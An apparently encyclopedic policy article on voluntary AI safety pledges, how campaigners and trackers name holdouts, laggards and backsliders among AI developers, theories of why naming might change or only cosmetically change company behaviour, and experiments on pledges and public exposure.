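# Public naming of holdouts and voluntary AI safety pledges

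## Voluntary AI safety pledges, their holdouts and those who keep score

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise by a company that builds AI systems to do something the law does not require, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. Governments have gathered these pledges from leading developers since 2023, usually announcing them at the White House or an international summit with a list of the signatories. Most of the pledges came with no body to check compliance. Researchers and campaign groups have partly filled this gap by *naming*, which means publishing which companies have not signed and which have signed but not delivered. They hope companies will sign and keep their promises to avoid being listed.

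### What the companies promised

The first large pledge came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Signatories made eight promises. They agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The other four promises covered markers on AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society,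 and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Much of what the companies promised is worded so loosely that it is hard to break. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording offered no test of whether a company had kept its word. One clause, for example, has companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To score the signatories, the researchers first had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. They also point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the promises or to inform the public about them. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not spell out how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. On that wording, a company could arguably find a danger, report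 it, and still release the model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter on this point. The British and South Korean governments announced them at an AI summit in Seoul with sixteen signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the signatories. Nine of them, all seven companies of the first wave plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each signatory promised that by the next summit, in France in February 2025, it would publish a *safety framework*, its own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The framework was to set thresholds, levels of risk the company would regard as intolerable, and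 say what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

Other passages loosen the promise. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give their reasons. They agreed only to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in judging whether a company follows its own framework. The text does not assign anyone to read the frameworks and decide whether they are adequate. Officials added later signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, puts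 the total number of later signatories at four: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

The G7 governments chose a questionnaire instead. Their Hiroshima AI Process began under the Japanese presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct for developers, then a reporting framework, which opened on 7 February 2025. Companies answer questions on seven areas of their practice, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers in full. The first batch, in April 2025, came from nineteen companies, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD warns readers that it does not review, screen or verify the answers, so a company can satisfy the framework with any answers it is willing to publish under its name. The OECD (2026) launched a second version in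 June 2026 and invites companies to update their reports every year.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary in a narrower sense. Makers of general-purpose models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign, and the code is one way to show that they meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Of the four pledges, only this one has an enforcer behind it. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order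 recalls start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Governments are still collecting pledges from AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Indian and international developers signed up to two more at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Holdouts, laggards and backsliders

A *holdout* is a company that has not signed a pledge, although it was asked to or plainly falls within the pledge's scope. Meta, which openly declined to sign the EU code, is a holdout. A *laggard* signed a pledge but did not fulfil it by the promised date. Mistral, the French developer, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but still had no published safety framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. A *backslider* met a promise and later weakened or withdrew it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts Anthropic,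 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in this group because all four have loosened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

Each of these labels describes how a company has handled a single promise. Meta declined to sign the EU code, published the framework it had promised at Seoul, and has since weakened its promise to pause. It can therefore count as a holdout, a company in good standing or a backslider, depending on the list.

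What a list counts matters just as much. *Uptake* means only signing or joining, as Apple did in July 2024. What changed inside Apple afterwards is a separate matter, and Wang and colleagues gave Apple the lowest score of all sixteen White House signatories.

*Paper compliance* is producing the document or report a pledge calls for, whatever its content. Even this can be hard to judge. METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The twelve in its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, do not include IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A more generous judge might have counted one or both.

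*Substantive compliance* means changing the conduct that the pledge is about, which often requires real sacrifice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) mention an instance from May 2025 in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Anthropic was about to launch Claude Opus 4 and could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. As a precaution, it secured the model's weights more tightly and made it harder for users to persuade the model to bypass its safeguards.

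*Durability* is whether a company keeps a promise once doing so is against the company's interests. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from the same policy its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one developer cannot solve a collective problem alone. Whether this also broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. They allow a company to revise its approach if it gives public reasons, which Anthropic did, but they also include a promise not to develop a model at all if nothing can reduce the risk.

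### Nine companies in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading developers and records where each stands on the pledges. The entries below use evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June 2026. In September, the EU column matched the signatory list on the European Commission's website.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | G7 reporting |
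|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Signed; framework published and "substantially implemented" | Signed | Report submitted |
| OpenAI (US) | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress | Signed | Report submitted |
| Google DeepMind (UK and US) | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress | Signed | Report submitted |
| Meta (US) | Signed; framework published and "substantially implemented" | Declined | No report |
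| xAI (US) | Signed; framework published, implementation in progress | Signed the safety and security chapter only | No report |
| Mistral (France) | Signed; no framework published | Signed | No report |
| Z.ai (China; signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) | Signed; no framework published | No public stance | No report; home country outside the G7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not signed | No public stance | No report; home country outside the G7 |
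| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Not signed | No public stance | No report; home country outside the G7 |

Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but whether it is "substantially implemented" is harder to check. In Anthropic's case, that entry rests on the company's own answers to a questionnaire, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. A framework marked "published" can also change. By November 2026, Anthropic's had reached version 3.4, the fifth version that year in METR's *Published company policies*, the current form of the running list.

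The blanks in the Chinese rows need careful reading. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes clear that eligibility for the G7 framework depends on where a company is based, so it makes little sense to call DeepSeek a holdout from it. That reason does not apply to Meta, xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba build the kind of model the Seoul commitments cover, and they have not signed. But in December 2024 both joined fifteen other Chinese companies in a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, which a list of Seoul holdouts would not show. They promised safety assessments before release and continued testing afterwards.

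Zhang and colleagues count eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having failed to publish a framework. METR's December 2025 list accounts for them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, along with the doubtful cases of IBM and Samsung. The list includes all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

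### Who keeps score

Two of the scorekeepers track the Seoul promise directly. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Tracker, which gives each signatory a letter grade for its framework. It announced its first results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, and found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It is unclear whether the tracker is still maintained; the Future of Life Institute did not include it in a July 2026 list of comparable projects. METR collects the published frameworks in one place without grading them, and states that inclusion is not an endorsement. It still maintains this list, and the 2025 version also named the signatories that had published nothing.

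SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates the content of companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), scores run from 0%, for a principle the framework never mentions, to 100%, for exemplary practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the criteria to the twelve frameworks then available to assess what each one commits its company to do. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, scoring companies on their safety practices more broadly. He last updated it in September 2025 and no longer maintains it.

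The Foundation Model Transparency Index is run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton and is not tied to any pledge. The researchers score developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the latest edition, which came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies.

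The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the widest scope. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts assign grades from A to F, weighting the indicators within each domain as they see fit. The institute then averages the grades. The fourth edition appeared in July 2026, and the institute plans two editions a year.

The institute's index counts signing pledges toward a company's grade. Its indicators include the Seoul commitments, the EU code, the G7 report and whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A company's grade may therefore improve only because it signed or took part. The scorekeepers are also not independent of one another. The institute takes its framework indicators, and much of the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, and it has drawn on AI Lab Watch for its record of safety research, so agreement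 between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Nearly all of these scorecards also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories using only the companies' own public material, and gave a zero when they found no adequate documentation. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Those companies may have guarded their models badly, or guarded them well and kept quiet for security reasons, and a score based on disclosure cannot distinguish between these cases. A company can also improve its score by publishing more about what it already does.

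### What nobody can compare

If a company publishes its safety framework a week after a campaign group lists it as missing, the list is only one possible explanation, as the frameworks published around the Seoul deadline show. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which preserves a copy of METR's list from March 2026, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February. Both companies published within days of the summit, which suggests that the date mattered to them, and before the Midas Project had announced any grades. They may have feared being named, wanted to avoid embarrassing the host governments, or simply worked to the deadline. The deadline cannot explain Anthropic's framework, which first came out in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments were made.

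Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five had also appeared in the previous edition of the institute's scorecard. A rise in a company's framework score over that period could therefore be due to the scorecard, preparation for SB 53, or both.

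The usual remedy is to compare the companies that signed, or that critics named, with similar ones that nobody approached. Twenty Seoul signatories and nine companies in the index leave very little to compare. The groups also differed from the start. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments scored higher, and that the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. All six had signed in the first wave. They include some of the world's largest companies and the best-known AI developers, with more staff to write reports and more journalists reading them. Such a pre-existing gap is a *selection effect*, and it would produce the same ranking even if signing had changed nothing.

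Holdouts also make a poor comparison group. DeepSeek and Alibaba answer to Chinese regulators and have made their own domestic pledge, so if they behave differently from OpenAI, the missing Seoul signature is only one of many possible reasons. The institute selects companies largely because they have the most capable models, so a developer important enough to serve as a comparison soon gets its own grade.

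Wang and colleagues suggest a partial solution for future pledges. Signatories would report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done about each promise, so that outsiders could judge whether the pledge had changed their behavior. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, and nobody can now reconstruct the baseline for the companies that signed then with any confidence.

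## Why naming might move a company, and why it might only produce signatures

Because there are so few AI companies to compare, this section relies partly on theory to suggest which ones ought to respond to naming and what a purely cosmetic response would look like. Most of that theory comes from research on voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to go further than pollution law requires and then advertise the fact.

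### Who is listening

Being listed as a holdout harms a company only if somebody reads the list and treats the company differently. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, expect ratings to matter most where a company's audiences care about what the rating measures and can penalise a bad rating. AI companies have at least four audiences that might meet both conditions.

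Customers can switch to a competitor, but one customer's switch barely affects how safe AI becomes, so each has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, observe that people often tell pollsters they will reward green companies and then don't. Green products do better when buyers benefit personally, as with the health benefits associated with organic food. By the same logic, a bank choosing an AI supplier may care about a safety framework if it reduces the bank's own legal risk, while someone choosing a chatbot for homework probably won't.

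Investors can sell their shares or demand better terms. Sharkey and Bromley note that even investors who don't care about the environment may read a poor environmental rating as a warning of clean-up costs or other liabilities. Potoski and Prakash add that investors may punish a company for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining, especially once its competitors have joined. If so, naming holdouts should affect companies more than naming signatories.

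Staff can resign and recruits can turn down offers. They may have more leverage than customers, since AI developers compete for a fairly small pool of researchers, some of whom worry about safety. Sharkey and Bromley describe a parallel among American law schools, which at first denounced the *U.S. News* rankings. Prospective students and employers used the rankings anyway, so the schools turned to activities that would raise their position, even where the benefit to students was unclear.

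Regulators can change how often they inspect a company. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to companies that joined 33/50, its programme for cutting toxic releases. Yet inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for everyone else, according to research that Potoski and Prakash cite. The European Commission openly favours signatories of its AI code. Lawmakers can go further and replace the pledge with a statute.

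Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Naming provides some of the first part and perhaps a little of the second, but any consequences have to come from the four audiences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers leading developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

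### Buying a reputation

Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary programme as a club. A *club good* is something that outsiders cannot use and that members can share without using it up, such as an uncrowded golf course. Here the good is a reputation, because only members may advertise their membership, and one member doing so takes nothing from the rest. The main cost of membership is following the club's rules. In return, members get a reputation that helps customers and investors, who cannot see inside a company, tell which companies are responsible.

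Before a factory can be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, it has to set up a management system and usually pays an outside auditor to check it. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* puts the initial cost at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. An AI company could sign the White House commitments without showing that it had spent any money on them.

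Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that joining a voluntary programme and following its rules are separate decisions. A company first decides whether the reputation is worth the obligations, and after joining, it considers whether it actually has to meet them. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the rules, a member can enjoy the reputation while doing almost nothing, and Delmas and Keller (2005) note that most voluntary programmes have no explicit sanctions for this. Potoski and Prakash call the remedies "swords": outside audits, disclosure of results, and penalties. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even where the standards are strong. Because it compares rules, it cannot show how many members do shirk.

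Some members fall short because they lack the staff or knowledge to comply, a problem that Potoski and Prakash think is most common among small firms. A small AI developer might miss a deadline for this reason, and naming it publicly will not give it the staff or knowledge it lacks. A template or technical help might do more.

In this theory, a club's organisers also face a trade-off. Strict rules make membership worth more but deter companies from joining, while lax rules attract members who have changed little. If every company joins, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. As the roster grows, membership becomes less informative about a company and absence becomes more informative. Pressure on holdouts should therefore be greatest when only a few remain. Naming also tempts organisers to relax the rules, because that is the easiest way to shorten a list of holdouts.

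### A reputation that competitors share

Companies also suffer for one another's mistakes. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this shared risk a *reputation commons*, comparing it to a pasture that any one herder can ruin for the rest. The standard example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Executives at other chemical companies concluded that their own safety records would not protect them if a competitor had the next accident. The American industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

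In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care helped. They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations in the days after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which had injured or killed someone. Accidents hurt these companies' share prices more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care was in place. But earlier studies had found that members of the programme cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Members may still have improved their accident safety, which is different from pollution. However, Responsible Care had no outside certification in those years, and the industry spent millions on advertising and opened its plants for thousands of tours, so the programme may have calmed investors without changing much else.

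Naming holdouts could prompt signatories to act if they share a reputation with the holdouts. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its quality depends on the worst contributor. If that holds in AI, a careful developer has a selfish reason to press a careless one to sign a pledge and keep it.

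Barnett and King point out, however, that companies share a reputation only where observers cannot judge them separately. A good scorecard helps observers tell companies apart, so it should give each company more reason to look after its own record and less reason to worry about anyone else's.

### Signing to keep the law away

Companies might also sign to make a law seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that, because political campaigns take the public's time and money, companies can avoid a stricter law by restraining themselves until the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth the effort of passing it. Their evidence suggests that this restraint can be real. American companies reduced their toxic releases as the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew.

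*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, in which fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for tough regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. So a single holdout weakens the whole industry's protection against tough regulation, and the other signatories benefit when it signs, whether or not the holdout keeps its pledge. Campaigners who persuade the last holdout to sign a weak pledge might remove one of the better arguments for a law.

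These findings are compatible if what companies offer depends on what the public can see. Large American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987, which makes it harder for them to keep up a false show of restraint. AI developers publish no comparable figure for how carefully they handle dangerous capabilities, so signing a pledge may earn them more political goodwill than it would earn a chemical company.

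### Saying one thing, or saying nothing

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how a company could sign in apparent good faith and carry on much as before. Organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. These structures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations *decouple* the two, keeping the structures for show while people do the job however it needs doing. They also avoid inspection, which would expose the gap. Outsiders such as accreditors and government agencies often take credentials at face value, in what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith".

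A safety framework could work the same way. A company in a hurry to launch might publish a thorough one and leave the launch decision with the people who always made it. Anyone counting published frameworks would count this as a success. Critics made a similar complaint about the UN Global Compact, a pledge on corporate responsibility, and researchers have since measured decoupling there directly.

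Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as simple fraud, because they think people who publicly display commitment often feel bound to make things work behind the scenes. The best argument for caring about paper compliance is probably that even a framework written mainly for outsiders might give a worried employee something to cite in a meeting about whether to launch.

The obvious answer to decoupling is to punish companies whose claims exceed their conduct. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model how companies respond to that threat. A company has two activities, and each turns out well, with value *u*, or badly, with the lower value *d*. The manager may or may not know the results, and can hide a known result but cannot lie about it. A manager who knows of one success and one failure greenwashes by reporting only the success. An activist investigates such reports and, with probability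 *α*, exposes the company and imposes a penalty *P*. The expected penalty for greenwash is *αP*, and the most a company can gain from it is *u* − *d*.

Once *αP* reaches *u* − *d*, greenwashing no longer benefits a company. Some companies then report their failures too, while others report nothing, because the activist in the model attacks half-truths but not silence. The choice depends on *r*, the probability, known to investors, that any given activity turns out well. When *r* is low, investors already expect failures, so even a mixed record improves the company's image and the manager reveals everything. When *r* is high, a mixed record would disappoint investors, so the manager reports nothing. With penalties this heavy, the dividing line is *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the chance that the manager knows how an activity turned out. If *θ* is 0.5, companies with *r* above about 0.67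 report nothing. If *θ* is 0.9, only those above about 0.91 do, because investors now suspect that a silent manager is hiding something.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that harsher policing of safety claims could silence the most trusted developers first. It also suggests that outsiders might counter this by insisting that companies test their AI systems and keep records, so that they can't plausibly claim ignorance. Researchers writing for LSE (2016) identify scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on how selectively companies report their environmental impact. But selective reporting can decline because companies reveal more or because they stop reporting, and only the first helps the public.

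The model doesn't include a penalty for silence, but AI scorecards often impose one. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored missing documentation as zero. Naming holdouts similarly penalizes companies that avoid exposure by promising nothing.

### One company's choice in numbers

A simple illustration puts these pressures together. The figures are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. A company facing a pledge has three options:

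- It can stay out, which costs *N* in bad publicity.
- It can sign and comply only for show. This costs 5 for the paperwork, plus a penalty of 300 if someone exposes it. With *p* as the chance of exposure, the expected cost is 5 + 300*p*.
- It can sign and really comply, which costs 100.

The company picks whichever is cheapest.

| Publicity cost *N* | Chance of exposure *p* | Stay out | Token compliance | Real compliance | Cheapest option |
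|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 100 | Stay out |
| 60 | 0.1 | 60 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 100 | Token compliance |
| 60 | 0.4 | 60 | 5 + 120 = 125 | 100 | Stay out |
| 110 | 0.4 | 110 | 5 + 120 = 125 | 100 | Real compliance |

In the first row, hardly anyone notices that the company has not signed, so it does not sign. In the second row, campaigners start publishing its name, which raises *N* to 60. The company signs without changing its practices, and the campaign can report a victory. In the third row, somebody begins checking signatories properly. Token compliance is now worse for the company than real compliance, but staying out is better than either, so it leaves. The company does what the pledge asks only in the last row, where holdouts face heavy pressure and signatories face serious checks.

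Neither kind of pressure can produce real compliance alone. The company chooses it only if *N* and 5 + 300*p* are both above 100, which requires *p* to be above roughly 0.32. If *p* is 0.1, the company would choose token compliance at 35 even if campaigners raised *N* to 1,000. Catching every cheat wouldn't be enough either if *N* were 60, because the company would stay out. Andrew King describes a similar combination in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In his account, effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and many also have third parties check compliance.

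I would not automatically count the third row as a failure, even though the pledge loses a signatory. The company behaves the same way as in the second row, and the public is no longer under a false impression. If the empty signature was helping to hold off a law, losing it could even be an improvement.

The same arithmetic explains backsliding, because pressure that was enough to make a company sign a pledge may be too weak to make it keep the pledge. Suppose the company in the last row has been complying, and competition then raises the cost of compliance from 100 to 150. If withdrawing costs the same 110 as never having signed, withdrawal is now the cheapest option. For the company to keep complying, the cost of leaving would have to rise above 150 and the chance of exposure above about 0.48.

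Real companies do not know these figures, and their managers disagree about them. The penalty for exposure will also vary, since a company known for its safety work has more to lose than one that never claimed to care about safety.

### How naming could backfire

A long list of holdouts may reassure the companies on it. Sharkey and Bromley describe how companies unsure what to do look to their peers for "social proof" of what is appropriate. They were discussing how good practice spreads, but bad practice could spread the same way. In the Midas Project's first results, ten of sixteen Seoul signatories fell short, so a late company could have seen that it was in the majority.

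Campaigners can reduce this risk by choosing which group to emphasise. In the same results, six companies had managed it, so the task was clearly possible. A campaign can emphasise the signatories while they are few, and turn to the holdouts once most of a company's direct competitors have signed. A tracker has less freedom to do this, because readers would have good reason to stop trusting it as a record if it named holdouts only once they were few enough to be embarrassed.

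The other danger is that naming punishes candour. A company that openly refuses to sign because it thinks a pledge is badly written, or doubts that it can comply, is named straight away, while one that signs with no intention of delivering gets good publicity for a time and perhaps is never checked. In the second row of the table, the honest refuser would lose 60, while the empty signer's expected loss is 35. With *N* at 60, refusing is worse for the company than signing emptily whenever the chance of exposure is below about 18%.

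Critics sometimes treat holdouts more gently than companies that sign. Lyon and Maxwell contrast BP, which talked about its efforts on global warming, with Exxon, long one of the loudest sceptics of climate change. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for best greenwash and paid less attention to Exxon. This kind of criticism removes the advantage of signing a pledge without acting on it, but it also discourages companies from promising anything.

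The best reply is to judge refusers and signatories by the same conduct. A scorekeeper can publish a refuser's reasons, list signing and delivery in separate columns, and give credit for safety work done outside the pledge. It can also check signatories soon after the deadline, before a company has benefited much from signing a pledge it isn't keeping. The Future of Life Institute's index already records delivery on the Seoul commitments as well as signing, although it still gives some credit for a signature alone.

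### Predictions the evidence can test

If naming has no effect, named companies should improve no faster than similar companies that nobody named. If the theories above are broadly right, several more specific patterns should appear:

- **Signatures come more easily than changed conduct.** Naming holdouts without checking signatories should raise uptake and produce documents, with little effect on how companies behave.
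- **Companies deliver what somebody checks.** A tracker that looks for a published framework should get frameworks. Changes in testing or launch decisions should depend on outsiders being able to observe them, which is easier to arrange in laboratory experiments on pledging than in a real company.
- **The audience matters.** Companies whose customers, recruits or regulators care about the issue and can act on it should respond more than companies without such an audience.
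- **The last few holdouts feel the most pressure.** Naming should work better once most competitors have signed, and could do harm while most have not.
- **Tougher checks drive some companies away.** Where scrutiny of signatories increases and pressure on holdouts does not, some companies should decline to sign, withdraw or publish less. Well-regarded companies should be among those that go quiet.
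- **Effort follows the threat of law.** Companies should do more while legislation looks likely and ease off when the threat recedes.
- **Promises weaken as they become expensive.** Backsliding should cluster where the cost of keeping a promise has risen and the penalty for abandoning it has not.

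## Experiments with random assignment on pledges and public exposure

Experimenters can avoid selection effects by randomly choosing who faces criticism, receives a warning or has their record shown to others. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so the treatment is the most likely explanation for any large difference between them later. Most participants in the experiments below were students, voters or tax debtors, but one experiment involved more than a thousand listed companies.

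### Promises and contributions in a laboratory game

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether criticism from peers makes people promise more, give more, or both. They modelled their game on the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and review one another's progress, but they did not mention climate to the players.

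The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of five. Each had 5 black chips worth €0.10 apiece and 15 red chips worth €1 apiece, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip, whatever its colour, paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

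A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up red ones. Above 50 contributed chips, a player who contributed a red chip gave up €1 and got back €0.45, from a €0.05 payment and a reduction in risk worth €0.40. The five players together gained €2.25 from that chip. The group therefore did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did better by keeping the red chips and relying on the others. AI developers face a similar temptation if a company that delays a risky model bears the losses alone while everyone benefits.

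Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then announced how much they intended to give, and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, but everyone could see everyone else's figures. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools, and the group saw each player's average grade. They graded each other after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's payout.

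When grading came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the average of 79 without grading. Pledges also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker. Grading before or between the contribution rounds had no statistically detectable effect on actual contributions. With grading at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without it, but a gap that large would appear about one time in nine even if grading had no effect. These groups had an average 62% risk of losing the €20, compared with 84% without grading.

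Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of grading on contributions. Grading seemed to work indirectly, through the group targets. Players with a higher group target pledged more, and each extra chip pledged was associated with about 0.3 of an extra chip contributed. The link between pledges and contributions is less certain than the other results because grading was randomly assigned but pledge size was not. Generous players may have pledged more and contributed more anyway.

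With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing. A low pledge therefore predicted a player's behavior better than a high one did. If the same is true of companies, signing a pledge is weaker evidence of how a company will behave than refusing outright, at least when the company that refuses has no separate reason to object to the pledge.

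The grades also show why a scorekeeper should wait for results. When players had only pledges to judge, they gave larger pledges better grades. The average grade worsened from 2.1 at that stage to 3.6 at the end of the game. Among players who had contributed equally, those who had promised more then received worse grades. Since no one could respond to a grade given at the end, any effect on contributions must have come from players expecting it. Announcing in advance that someone will check whether companies keep their pledges may therefore influence them more than praising them when they sign.

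These students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which is rarely possible with an AI company's safety work. But they knew one another only by letters from A to E, and they had no customers or staff to lose over a poor grade. A company could therefore respond to criticism more or less strongly than the students did.

### A letter to 300 companies

*The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) reports an experiment on real companies, run with a provider of stock indices, the lists of shares that many investment funds follow. The provider's climate indices were due to phase out companies without a "science-based target", an emissions target that a nonprofit, the Science Based Targets initiative, has checked against the goals of the Paris Agreement. Heeb and Kölbel randomly picked 300 of the 1,227 companies in the indices that had no such target or commitment on record.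 In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chairs of those 300 companies to explain the rule and ask them to commit to a target by the end of the year.

A year later, 63 of the 300 companies (21.0%) had made a commitment or set a target, compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7%). The letters therefore led about 16 companies to act that would not otherwise have done so in that time. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Heeb and Kölbel estimate that a letter made a company a third more likely to commit, with a plausible range from 6% to 64%.

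All of this first-year increase was in promises. In the group that received letters, 17.0% had formally promised to set a target within two years, against 11.2% of the others. Verified targets were about as common in both groups, at 4.0% with letters and 4.5% without. A company can send a commitment letter within a few months but usually needs longer to work out a target and have it approved, so the lack of an increase in verified targets doesn't mean the promises were empty.

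Later results are more encouraging. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a retitled version with an updated abstract, reports that the letters raised the share of companies with a commitment or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years and reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. This is the best experimental evidence here that a request can change companies' actions as well as their promises.

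However, the emissions figure is surprisingly large. If it is an average across all the companies that received letters, the extra committers cannot explain it alone. They made up 6.4% of the group, so the average reduction would have been only 6.4% even if they had all stopped emitting. Either many other recipients cut their emissions, or the estimate is too high. Some companies may also have changed how they calculate the emissions they report.

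The experiment randomized whether a company's chair received a private letter about the exclusion rule, so it did not test public naming. Companies that received no letter faced the same rule and appeared in the same public register. AI campaigners could send similar letters before they publish a list of holdouts, ideally with the help of a large customer or investor that will act on the answer. Heeb and Kölbel warn that the result may not extend to costlier requests, less senior letter-writers or vaguer threats.

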